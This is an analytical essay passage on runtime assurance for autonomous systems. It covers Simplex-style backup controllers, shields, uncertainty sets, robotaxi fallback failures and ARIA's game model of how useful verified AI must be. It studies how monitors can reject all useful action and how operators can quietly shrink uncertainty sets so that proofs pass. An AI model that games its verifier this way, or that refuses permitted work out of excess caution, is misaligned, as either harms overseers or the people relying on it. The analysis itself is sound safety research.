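Suppose a car is travelling at 20 metres per second (72 kilometres per hour) towards a stationary lorry, and the backup policy is to brake as hard as the road allows. The stopping distance is

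v²/(2μg),

where v is the speed, g is the acceleration due to gravity (about 10 metres per second squared) and μ is the friction between tyres and road. Friction is about 0.8 on dry asphalt and 0.1 on ice. The monitor checks every half second, during which the car covers 10 metres. It lets the main controller hold its speed only if the car could still stop after those 10 metres.

If the uncertainty set contains a range of friction values, only the lowest one matters. The last column of the table is for a winding road with 60 metres of visibility, where the car must always be able to stop within that distance.

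| Lowest friction in the set | Stopping distance from 20 m/s | Distance from the lorry at which the backup takes over | Highest speed with a 60 m view |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 25 m | 35 m | 27.2 m/s |
| 0.5 | 40 m | 50 m | 22.1 m/s |
| 0.2 | 100 m | 110 m | 14.5 m/s |
| 0.1 | 200 m | 210 m | 10.5 m/s |
| 0.02 | 1,000 m | 1,010 m | 4.8 m/s |

Extending the set from 0.8 down to 0.5 makes the car brake 15 metres earlier, which few passengers would notice. Extending it to 0.2 makes the car brake 110 metres from the lorry, even on dry asphalt.

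The backup makes verification much easier. To approve a one-hour drive as a single plan, the verifier would have to account for everything other drivers might do in that hour, and no plan would pass. With the backup, it has to check only the next half-second of driving and the stop that might follow, which takes four seconds when friction is 0.5. Each approval leaves the car able to stop, so the next check starts from a recoverable state. The car can therefore complete the drive as 7,200 separately approved half-second intervals.

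Model errors can still accumulate over 7,200 checks, but fewer of them matter. An error about next Tuesday's traffic is irrelevant, and an error about braking does harm only if the car has to brake hard. However, the error and the need to brake hard can occur together, because ice can cause both.

### Checking that a backup plan still exists

In the original Simplex design, engineers must prove in advance that the backup works throughout its recoverable region. No general method produces such a proof for nonlinear systems. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021) avoid needing this proof in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* by checking one concrete backup plan at a time.

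At each step, the main controller proposes a command. A backup planner, which needs no verification, adds commands that should bring the system to a state where it can safely remain, such as parked at the roadside. A decision module then checks the combined plan against every disturbance the model allows. If the plan passes, the system carries out the plan's first command and stores the rest. If the plan fails, or the check takes too long, the system carries out the next command from the last plan that passed.

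Mehmood and colleagues prove that a system that starts with a safe stored plan stays safe whatever the main controller and the planner do, provided that the module never accepts an unsafe plan. They point out that safety alone is trivial to achieve, since a module that rejects every plan satisfies the theorem. In their simulation of robots crossing a circle, the robots start at rest and their first stored plan is to stay at rest. A module that rejected every plan would keep them there forever, and the safety proof would still hold for this do-nothing solution.

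They therefore prove a second theorem, about what they call transparency. The main controller keeps full control if each of its commands leaves some safe plan available, the planner always finds such a plan, and the module accepts every safe plan. A larger uncertainty set makes the first condition harder to meet, because a safe plan has to work under every disturbance in the set.

In a test with 12 simulated robots, the module rejected 10 proposals, and all the robots still reached their goals. The closest pair came within 1.724 units of each other, just above the allowed minimum of 1.7. With four simulated F-16 aircraft, an existing collision-avoidance method kept them at least 5,342 feet apart. The black-box method let them pass within 1,600 feet of each other, just above its minimum of 1,500, so they made much smaller detours. With three aircraft, the existing method let two of them come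 within 175 feet of each other, while the black-box method kept them 1,602 feet apart.

The module had exact models in these tests. Mehmood and colleagues also ran the check with uncertain positions and velocities, but they measured its computing time (about 2 milliseconds), not the number of extra rejections. A rough calculation suggests that the uncertainty would cause some extra rejections. If each robot's position were uncertain by 0.1 units, two robots that appeared to be 1.724 apart might be only 1.524 apart, so the module would have to reject that approach.

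### Shields

A **shield** removes risky actions from the main controller's list before it chooses. Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*, compute the probability that each action will lead to an accident within a fixed number of steps, assuming the safest possible choices afterwards. The shield allows an action if

δ × (risk of the action) ≤ (risk of the safest action),

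where δ is between 0 and 1. With δ = 0.5, an action may be up to twice as risky as the safest one.

If three actions have risks of 0.02, 0.03 and 0.10, the shield allows the first two. If the risks rise to 0.3, 0.5 and 0.9, it still allows the first two, whereas a fixed limit of 0.05 would allow none. The shield therefore always allows at least one action, but it puts no limit on the risk it accepts.

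If a system has a default action with zero risk, such as standing still, the rule makes the shield block every action that carries any risk, unless δ is zero. A relative limit therefore prevents an empty feasible set but can make a do-nothing solution more likely. Also allowing a small fixed amount of extra risk would solve this.

When the controller stops making progress, Jansen and colleagues lower δ to allow riskier actions, then restore it once progress resumes. This is reasonable in a computer game, but a grid controller with a fixed limit on blackouts can't accept more risk to start making progress again.

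They tested the shield on the game Pac-Man, looking ten steps ahead. They kept this horizon short partly because errors in the learned model of the ghosts build up. During training, the shield raised the win rate from 4 to 84 per cent in a small maze with one ghost, and from 1 to 7 per cent in a larger maze with three. In the largest maze, with four ghosts, the player never won with or without the shield, because ten steps weren't enough to foresee being surrounded. In a simulated warehouse, shielding the eight crossings nearest the exit raised the success rate from 16 to 71 per cent.

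Dalrymple proposes using shields during training, so that the main policy never practises actions the verifier would reject. This should reduce switching later. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) describes an earlier variant of Simplex in which the backup passes some information to the main controller to reduce unnecessary fallbacks.

### Checking the model during operation

A monitor that relies on a wrong model may switch too late. *RSimplex* (Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha, 2018) therefore adds an uncertainty monitor, which can trigger the switch even when the system seems to be well within its safe limits. Dalrymple's plan likewise includes tools that check incoming data against the world model, especially against the claims that a safety proof depends on.

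The braking car could test its model by touching the brakes lightly and measuring how much the wheels slip. Suppose the model puts friction at 0.5 or more, but the true value is 0.2. The monitor will switch 50 metres from the lorry, but the car needs 100 metres to stop. This check can prevent the crash only if it detects the error at least 2.5 seconds before the planned switch. If the road is dry until the last 60 metres and then icy, no tyre measurement will reveal the problem in time.

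The backup also has to work when the model check fails. If the main controller and the backup both assume friction of at least 0.5, neither guarantee holds when friction is lower. This is why the backup's weaker assumptions matter in Dalrymple and colleagues' design.

Measurements can also delay the switch. *Robust Adaptive Backup Control Barrier Functions* (2026) presents a filter that estimates a simulated drone's mass, inertia and other unknowns in flight, with certified limits on the error of each estimate. The filter tightens the safety conditions along the backup's path by those limits. If the car's estimate of friction is 0.5, give or take 0.3, the backup must take control 110 metres from the lorry. If the error is at most 0.1, the backup can wait until the car is 60 metres away.

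### Switching in recent experiments

In *Recoverability, Not Invariance*, Berrueta, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) tested how wrong the main controller's model can be when the backup's model is sound. A simulated drone had to fly past an obstacle with a radius between 0.66 and 0.80 metres. The main controller planned for a radius of only 0.30 metres, while the backup planned for the full 0.80. The system followed the main controller's fast route, then switched once to the backup and stayed with it.

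| Method | Flights without a collision | Average time to goal |
|---|---|---|
| Safety filter that assumes a radius of 0.30 m | 0 of 20 | – |
| Filter that blends main and backup commands | 20 of 20 | 6.7 s |
| Single switch to the backup | 20 of 20 | 5.2 s |

The main controller's false assumption did no harm because the safety argument only required the backup's model to include the real obstacle. In seven of the 20 flights, the drone reached the edge of the certified region before the planned moment and switched successfully there. Berrueta and colleagues also used the method on a full-size racing car in the rain, where it repeatedly recovered the car from an aggressive racing line.

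If a system waits too long to correct a plan, there may be no valid correction left. In *RAYA* (2026), a real drone had to fly six figures of eight in the wind from two fans, either carrying a 3-gram weight or with one motor weakened by 40 per cent. The RAYA controller, which considers recoverability while planning and can sacrifice the task to preserve it, completed all five flights in each condition, while three alternatives completed none. One alternative corrected the plan only after the planner had finished. It found no valid correction in 93.2 per cent of attempts when the aerodynamics differed from the model, and in 97.9 per cent with the weakened motor.

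Looking further ahead has a price too. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) measured unnecessary interventions in drives without any faults.

| Steps predicted ahead | Safe behaviour wrongly rejected | Fallbacks per mission | Missions completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.17 | 83% |
| 2 | 2% | 0.67 | 67% |
| 4 | 8% | 1.50 | 83% |
| 6 | 11% | 1.50 | 67% |

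In the same benchmark, monitors that looked only one or two steps ahead reacted too late to problems. They triggered many fallbacks and still failed to keep missions achievable, so the paper recommends looking four steps ahead. The completion rates are consistent with five and four successes out of six, and if those are the counts, the differences between the rates mean little. The rise in wrongful rejections is more informative.

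A system that often switches to its backup can still perform well. *Aero-VPA* (2026) reports that a shield raised one drone controller's successes on a difficult mission from 6 or 7 out of 36 to 19 or 20. Across five versions of the controller, the shield made the drone back off about once per mission and nudged it about twice, and its barrier rule was active for 11 to 13 seconds. The researchers had turned off the shield's cap for uncertainty, so a shield that also responded to uncertainty in its model might intervene more often.

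*SAFE-CHEM* (2026) tested a simulated chemistry robot that switched to a backup when its learned policy was uncertain. Switching raised the success rate in every experiment. The most permissive threshold worked best for lifting an object, with 99.3 per cent success. For a more precise task, a stricter threshold helped because it triggered the backup more often. This backup could evidently complete much of the task itself. At the same switching rate, a backup that can only stop would leave many tasks unfinished.

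### When the backup needs the large set too

The backup relieves the main policy of the large uncertainty set but still has to cope with it. Berrueta and colleagues give an exact condition for their method. Suppose that the backup steers the drone back towards a safe path, reducing its deviation at a rate of γ per second, and that disturbances can increase the deviation by at most d per second. The recoverable region contains all states within a distance r of the path. The drone is sure to stay in it if

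d ≤ γr.

For example, if r is 1 metre and γ is 0.2 per second, the backup can tolerate disturbances of up to 0.2 metres per second. If disturbances never exceed 0.1 metres per second, the drone eventually settles within 0.5 metres of the path, whereas a drone following a stored plan with no corrections could drift 1 metre in ten seconds and keep drifting. If disturbances can reach 0.21 metres per second, the guarantee fails everywhere in the region. Widening the region would help, but an obstacle 1 metre away may prevent that.

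The condition is sufficient but not necessary. Some of the simulated gusts were stronger than it allows, but the drone still stayed within its region on every flight. A verifier that required a proof covering those gusts would have rejected the flights.

As the uncertainty set grows, the braking car's recoverable region shrinks. If the set includes friction as low as 0.02 and the car can see 60 metres ahead, the region contains no speed above 4.8 metres per second, roughly a running pace. If the main controller keeps trying to reach 20 metres per second, the monitor will keep switching control to the brakes. If the set includes zero friction, the car can recover only when it is stationary, so the verifier will never allow it to move.

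A better backup can avoid this by depending less on what is uncertain. On steep mountain roads, for example, engineers build gravel escape lanes that stop a lorry even if its brakes have failed. A lorry within reach of such a lane can recover even when the uncertainty set includes complete brake failure. A system can also have several levels of backup, each covering more possibilities than the last but with a weaker guarantee. The car might brake normally if friction is at least 0.5 and steer onto a gravel verge if it is lower, where the specification allows damage to the car but not harm to people.

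Handing a grid back to its human operators is harder to analyse, because nobody has a formal model for computing their recoverable region. A developer can estimate it from past emergencies, but the guarantee then depends on how accurate that estimate is.

### Deployment with a time limit

Dalrymple and colleagues propose deploying a system for fixed periods. The system shuts down or moves to a safe mode if the verifier hasn't approved it again by the end of its period. Each proof is easier because it covers only a limited number of steps. Black-Box Simplex is an extreme version of this, since each approval covers one command and the backup plan that follows it.

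A shorter period also keeps the uncertainty set smaller, because a grid operator can forecast tomorrow's demand much more accurately than demand in three months. Before each renewal, engineers can correct any errors they found in the network model during the last period.

Renewal without new information doesn't reduce the total risk, which accumulates over periods as it does over steps. A year contains about 105 periods of 1,000 five-minute steps. If each period has an independent 1 per cent chance of failure, the probability of a year without failure is only about 35 per cent. The developer needs a much stronger guarantee for each period, or evidence from earlier periods that justifies one.

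As with the robot's unsealed bolt hole, the specification must also cover the state the system leaves behind. Here, the reason is that the backup may depend on that state. Suppose the controller can draw on a hydroelectric reservoir and meets its limit on blackouts every week by using slightly more water than flows in. By February the reservoir is nearly empty, the verifier rejects every dispatch, and the operators who take over have little water left to generate power.

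## Whether doing nothing is safe, and what it costs

When the verifier rejects every useful action, the outcome depends on what the default action does. Three questions decide whether a do-nothing solution is acceptable:

1. Does the default action meet the safety specification under the same uncertainty set as every other action?
2. Does it stay safe as the situation changes?
3. Can people tolerate the loss of usefulness?

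The default is safe now if its slack is not negative, and it stays safe if the same is true in every state the system might reach while waiting. As in the earlier reservoir example, handing a grid to its human operators may be safe one month and dangerous a few months later.

A system that only gives answers usually has a safe default, which is to decline to answer. If a drug-design system proposes no molecule, the chemists are no worse off than before they asked. A system already in control of something has no such default. An insulin pump, for example, should stop when a patient's blood sugar is falling dangerously low. But if it stays off, a patient who makes no insulin can become seriously ill within hours.

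| System | Default action | Safe at first? | Safe some hours later? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug-design assistant | Propose nothing | Yes | Yes |
| Grid controller | Keep the schedule and call the operators | Usually | Only if the operators take over in time |
| Insulin pump | Stop the insulin | Yes, if blood sugar is low | No |
| Car on a motorway | Stop in its lane | Rarely | No |

Driverless taxis provide the best public record of default actions going wrong. They lack the proofs that guaranteed-safe AI requires, but they also need a fallback action for cases of high uncertainty.

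### A car that should have stayed still

On 2 October 2023, a hit-and-run driver in San Francisco struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise. The robotaxi braked too late, ran over her and stopped with her underneath. About a twentieth of a second later, it started moving again to pull over and dragged her some 20 feet at up to 7.7 miles per hour. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) reconstructs these events from two outside reports that Cruise commissioned.

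The car was carrying out its default action. The industry calls the aim of such a manoeuvre a **minimal risk condition**, a stable stopped state that reduces the risk of a crash. Koopman points out that the risk in this state need not be minimal.

Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024) reported that the car's software misclassified the collision as a side impact. Pulling out of traffic is sensible after a side impact, but not with a person under the car. Staying still would have been tolerable in either case, though it would have blocked a lane. A verifier whose uncertainty set contained both possibilities would have rejected the pull-over.

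The car's software had braked because an unidentified object ahead might have been a person, but two seconds later it moved the car off without allowing for that possibility. A side camera showed the pedestrian's lower legs throughout. The dragging ended only because her body made a wheel slip, which triggered a different fallback that stopped the car. Otherwise, the car might have continued for up to 100 feet. Remote assistants connected within five seconds, when the car was already moving.

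Cruise says California suspended its driverless permits on 24 October, partly because the state's Department of Motor Vehicles said the company had failed to disclose the dragging. In November, Cruise recalled the software in 950 vehicles. According to NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025), the US road-safety regulator's summary of its investigation, Cruise said the updated software would have kept the car stationary. The remedy was therefore a more passive default. Cruise had ceased operations by the time the regulator closed the case in January 2025.

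### Cars that should have moved

Staying still causes different problems. On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco. Fortune (2025) reported that some Waymo driverless cars stopped in the middle of intersections and forced other drivers to swerve round them.

Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, and they crossed more than 7,000 dark lights that day. But a car sometimes asks a remote worker to confirm its choice, and by default it waits for the answer. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) says that a spike in these requests created a backlog and that the delays added to the congestion.

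The design relied on remote workers answering quickly, as they had in smaller outages. Suppose they can answer 10 requests a minute and normally get four. If a power cut raises the number to 15, the backlog grows by five a minute. After 20 minutes, 100 cars are waiting, and the next car to ask will wait ten minutes. The loss of mobile networks may have made the incident worse. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) describes it as an example of what can happen when robotaxis lose contact with their remote helpers.

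Waymo suspended the service on Saturday evening and told its cars to pull over and park. Tow-truck operators said they spent hours removing cars before service resumed on Sunday afternoon. Waymo then began sending its cars information about regional outages so they could cross dark intersections "more decisively".

A larger failure followed in Wuhan, China, on 31 March 2026. *Over 100 Self-Driving Robotaxis Stop Working Simultaneously* (Spooky, 2026), citing the city's traffic police, reports that more than 100 robotaxis run by the technology company Baidu stopped working and that some passengers spent up to 90 minutes inside. Some couldn't open the doors, and others were afraid to step out into heavy traffic.

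凤凰网科技's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), a commentary on a Chinese news site, attributes the stoppage to a lost connection to Baidu's cloud servers. The lost connection triggered a "minimal risk strategy" that stopped the cars where they were, including on the city's ring roads, and several other vehicles hit them from behind. The emergency buttons inside the cars didn't bring effective help, so traffic police had to rescue one passenger from an elevated road after nearly two hours.

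The assumption that failed here was that a car is safest standing still when it loses its connection. Baidu suspended its Wuhan service the next day, and most of the cars were still parked under covers in July. A draft national standard, completed in June, requires a driverless car to handle a lost connection with its own onboard systems. *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis* (San Vicente, 2026) reports that China began authorising robotaxis again in July after a suspension of several months.

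Even a car that stops in a harmless place may not be able to wait there indefinitely. On 4 July 2026, crowds leaving a firework display stopped traffic in northern San Francisco. *Waymo robotaxis stalled and caught fire on July 4* (Popa, 2026) reports that Waymo cars ran out of charge and blocked the road. Waymo said the cars had used up their batteries while idling in the jam (箫雨, *美国自动驾驶出租车独立日趴窝Waymo回应*). Nobody was hurt, but tow trucks had to remove the cars. Waymo announced no specific change, saying only that it was always looking for ways to cope better with major disruptions.

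The battery is part of the second of the three questions. Suppose a stationary car uses 2 kilowatts for its computers, sensors and air conditioning. It can wait ten hours with 20 kilowatt-hours left, but only two hours with 4. A verifier that checked the default only at the moment of stopping would give the same result in both cases.

### When every system takes its default at once

A default action that is safe for one car can be unsafe for a fleet. Suppose a car stopped in a fast lane has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being hit in any minute. Over 90 minutes, its risk is about 0.9 per cent. If 100 cars do the same and the risks are independent, the chance that at least one is hit is about 59 per cent.

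In San Francisco and Wuhan, a single power cut or lost connection stopped many cars at once, so the stops were not independent. A safety case that multiplies the chance of one car stopping by the harm from one stopped car does not account for this. Axios raised a worse possibility, that hundreds of stopped robotaxis could block emergency services during an earthquake or fire.

The same problem could arise with certified controllers. If 50 neighbouring grid controllers share a world model and a storm creates conditions the model doesn't cover, all 50 may hand over to human operators in the same minute. The operators' record of handling single emergencies would then be poor evidence that the default is safe. The specification has to cover simultaneous handovers, or the developers have to stagger them and check that enough people are on duty.

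### How useful a safe system has to be

Even if the default is safe and stays safe, people may not accept a system that often does nothing. Dalrymple writes in his plan for ARIA that a system's safety doesn't matter unless the system is "an acceptable substitute for less safe alternatives".

Dalrymple's plan aims for developers to use the most advanced AI only inside systems with quantitative guarantees, and eventually to use those systems to defend humanity against dangerous AI. That defence should be ready in less than 15 years. Until then, the systems should deliver more than 5 per cent of the potential value of unconstrained AI. Dalrymple argues that rival developers would have good reason to agree to the plan if it met these targets.

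The argument rests on a small game model, which ARIA (2024) set out in Appendix B of the plan. Two players race to develop advanced AI. Each chooses either a safe design or a mainstream one, and the model makes these assumptions:

- Winning with mainstream AI that causes no accident is worth 1, and an accident is worth 0 to both players.
- The loser to a successful mainstream player gets 0.1. Safe designs share their benefits, so the loser to a safe player gets 99 per cent of what the winner gets.
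- Mainstream AI has a 50 per cent chance of an accident, and a safe design has a 0.6 per cent chance.
- If both players choose the same design, each wins half the time. A safe player facing a mainstream one wins only 5 per cent of the time.

A safe design that avoids an accident is worth a fraction α of the mainstream value. For the first T years it earns only a fraction α₀ of what mainstream AI would earn, and after that it earns the full amount. Because the players value early returns more than late ones, the model discounts the future at 5.33 per cent a year, the US central bank's interest rate when Dalrymple wrote. This gives

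α = α₀(1 − γᵀ) + γᵀ, where γ = 1/1.0533.

The term γᵀ is the share of all discounted value that arrives after year T. With T = 10, about 59 per cent arrives after the restricted period and 41 per cent during it. If safe systems capture 16.9 per cent of the value during that period, α is about 0.66. The table shows a player's expected payoff in that case.

| Player's choice | Rival chooses safe | Rival chooses mainstream |
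|---|---|---|
| Safe | 0.66 | 0.08 |
| Mainstream | 0.51 | 0.28 |

If the rival chooses the safe design, the player does better to choose it too, with a payoff of 0.66 rather than 0.51. A player who defected would win the race 95 per cent of the time, but half of those wins would end in an accident.

The kind of game depends on α. When α is below about 0.28, both players would rather race with mainstream AI than both be safe, which the plan calls deadlock. Between about 0.28 and 0.51, they face a prisoner's dilemma, in which both would gain from a safe agreement but each would gain more by breaking it. Above about 0.51, the game is a stag hunt, in which neither player gains by breaking a safe agreement, so the agreement is a Nash equilibrium.

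With these parameters, the formula also gives the least interim value α₀ that keeps a safe agreement stable for each length of restricted period.

| Restricted period | Share of unconstrained AI's value needed meanwhile |
|---|---|
| 13 years or less | None |
| 15 years | 9% |
| 20 years | 23% |
| 30 years | 37% |
| For ever | 51% |

At the headline figures of exactly 15 years and 5 per cent, α is about 0.49, which narrowly misses the target, and the game is still a prisoner's dilemma. An interim value of 5 per cent is enough only if the period lasts about 14 years or less.

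The first row matters more for do-nothing solutions. In this model, safe systems could produce nothing of value for 13 years and the agreement would still hold, because the players expect the full benefits afterwards. But a system that does nothing can't end the restricted period. If the uncertainty set is so large that no useful action passes, T has no limit and the last row applies, where safe systems must produce about half the value of unconstrained ones. Dalrymple's earlier concession that the easiest tasks to specify may not end the acute risk period therefore damages this argument much more than a low α₀ would.

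### What happens when the assumptions change

The result depends heavily on the 50 per cent accident risk. ARIA chose this figure as the "minimally confident" one, halfway between certain success and certain disaster, rather than estimating it from evidence. A safe agreement is stable only if α is slightly higher than the chance that mainstream AI avoids an accident. The table below keeps the other parameters unchanged, with an interim value of 5 per cent.

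| Chance of an accident with mainstream AI | Longest restricted period that keeps the agreement stable |
|---|---|
| 10% | 2 years |
| 20% | 4 years |
| 50% | 14 years |
| 90% | 56 years |

Someone who thinks mainstream AI is fairly safe will therefore tolerate very little inaction, while someone who expects disaster will tolerate decades of it. The model can't show which of them is right, but it shows why they would judge the same cautious system so differently.

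The discount rate has a similarly large effect on how long an agreement lasts. At 1 per cent a year, which ARIA uses in a second chart to represent concern for the distant future, an interim value of 5 per cent would sustain an agreement for about 74 years. At 10 per cent a year, the agreement would last less than eight. A start-up that may run out of money in two years probably discounts the future more steeply than a government does.

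Even in a stag hunt, racing remains a second equilibrium. A player who expects the rival to choose mainstream AI gets 0.28 by doing the same and 0.08 by choosing the safe design. With the payoffs above, the safe choice is better only if the player is at least 57 per cent sure that the rival will make it too. The plan also marks a less favourable point, 13 years and 6 per cent, as what people might believe after a successful programme. The player would have to be about 87 per cent sure at that point. Coordinating on the safe design is harder with more players. If each of five rivals is independently 90 per cent likely to choose it, the chance that all five do so is 59 per cent.

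The value of unconstrained AI also changes over time. In November 2025, Dalrymple told ARIA that every frontier model of the previous 12 months had been more capable than he expected. If safe systems handle a fixed list of tasks while other AI keeps improving, the safe systems' share of the total value falls even if they work perfectly.

Ammann wrote in May 2026 that a timely international consensus on this way of using AI had become less likely, so ARIA's programme has shifted its focus to making society more resilient. This lowers the standard for usefulness. A verified controller for a water system now only has to be better than the one the water company already has, rather than capture 5 per cent of the value of all AI.

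### The case for accepting inaction

The best argument for accepting a cautious system is that people can see a refusal and reverse it. Waymo's service in San Francisco resumed the day after the power cut, but a software update could not undo the injuries to the pedestrian whom the Cruise car dragged. If a grid controller refuses a good dispatch, the company loses some money and can try again in five minutes.

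This argument is weaker when nobody knows what the system would have done. Passengers notice when a car stops, but a hospital may not notice that a treatment system has withheld a good recommendation from one patient in ten. Some refusals also can't be reversed. A patient who gets the right drug a week late may already have suffered the damage it would have prevented. Developers could measure these losses by having doctors review a random sample of refusals.

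Cautious systems can also be valuable within a limited area. After California barred Waymo from its freeways in November 2026, the company said it was still providing more than half a million passenger trips a week on other streets (Popa, 2026, *California bans Waymo from freeways after work zone incursions*). Ammann similarly looks for applications that could each bring benefits of hundreds of millions of pounds a year once mature.

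Those sums would justify the individual projects, but they are far below the original threshold. If unconstrained AI could produce £1 trillion of value a year, 5 per cent would be £50 billion, or 100 applications worth £500 million each. Dalrymple and colleagues argue that guaranteed-safe AI could plausibly remain competitive with systems that lack guarantees. Waymo's half a million taxi trips a week show that a restricted service can attract customers, but they don't test this claim, because its cars have no such guarantee.

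### The case against it

When a system does nothing, the harm it could have prevented still happens. Suppose human drivers injured someone once in every 100,000 trips and robotaxis did so half as often. Moving half a million weekly trips from robotaxis to human drivers would then cause two or three more injuries a week. Nobody would trace these injuries to the decision to stop the robotaxis, and a specification that counts only harm relative to inaction would leave them out. Ammann makes a related point about trust, warning that society may fail to adopt beneficial uses of AI because nobody can verify them.

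A second objection is that people who find a safe system useless will turn to an unconstrained one. The game model assumes that people respond to incentives in this way, and ARIA's retreat from seeking a consensus suggests that the incentives are currently unfavourable. The robotaxi cases provide little evidence either way, because the less cautious alternative may be a taxi with a human driver rather than another AI system. In software, however, a programmer whose verified coding assistant refuses a request can paste it into an ordinary chatbot within seconds.

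The downside of a refusal therefore depends on who controls the alternatives. A grid company can forbid its operators to use an uncertified controller, so a refusal returns the decision to people. A company that sells a certified chatbot to the public can't forbid its customers to use uncertified ones, so each refusal may only move the risk to a competitor's product.

### Pressure to loosen the constraints

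If the system can't prove that any useful action is safe, operators can also keep the system but remove models from the uncertainty set until it can. This is hard to detect because the resulting proof is valid for the smaller set.

The temptation to choose a smaller uncertainty estimate is greatest when the default has no slack, because a slightly smaller estimate can then take a controller from idle to fully active, as it did with the battery. An engineer could defend either estimate, but the controller earns money only when it is active.

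Honest engineers can produce the same result by re-estimating the uncertainty set until it permits an action. Suppose an action is unsafe and an adequate set would rule it out, but each estimate has a 5 per cent chance of being too small to do so. If the engineers stop at the first estimate that permits the action, ten independent attempts give them a 40 per cent chance of approving it. They can avoid this by fixing the method for choosing the set before they know which actions it will permit, and by recording every later change with the evidence for it.

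Before the 2023 crash, Cruise had drawn intense criticism because its stopped cars blocked streets. Koopman speculates that this criticism may have influenced the car's design and made it so quick to clear the lane, but the outside reports don't confirm this. He advises waiting briefly for remote assistance after a collision, despite any public pressure to keep traffic moving.

Waymo's response to the power cut is harder to classify because the company announced two changes together. It said it was refining its confirmation requests, which it had introduced "out of an abundance of caution" when its fleet was smaller, to match its current scale. It was also giving the cars new information. A car with information about a power cut can rule out some other explanations for a dark signal, which justifies using a smaller uncertainty set. Asking for fewer confirmations without new information would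 simply relax the safeguard. Outsiders cannot easily tell how much each change contributes to the cars' new decisiveness.

The draft Chinese standard keeps lost connections among the possibilities that a car must handle and requires a better default response to them. This takes more engineering work than shrinking the set of possibilities, because the car must be able to find a safe place to stop without outside help, but it addresses what happened in Wuhan.

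Waymo's freeway problems came from cars that kept driving. On 5 November 2026, three cars drove into a construction closure near San Francisco, and the next day another tried to pass police cars that were holding back traffic. Similar incidents in May had already led the company to stop freeway rides until late July and to recall the software in 3,871 vehicles. Hogan's *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* describes a further recall in November, covering closed freeway lanes and intersections where police direct traffic.

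Neither Popa nor Hogan connects these errors with the changes after the power cut, so the errors are not evidence that the loosening caused harm. They do show that there can also be pressure for more caution. The regulator issues orders when cars enter closed lanes, just as drivers and city officials complain when cars are stranded.

California responded by narrowing the task. Its order took effect on 11 November and bars driverless Waymo cars from every freeway in the state until the company shows that they can detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles. The ban covers driverless testing as well as passenger rides, so Waymo will presumably have to collect that evidence in simulation, on closed tracks, or with a human driver.
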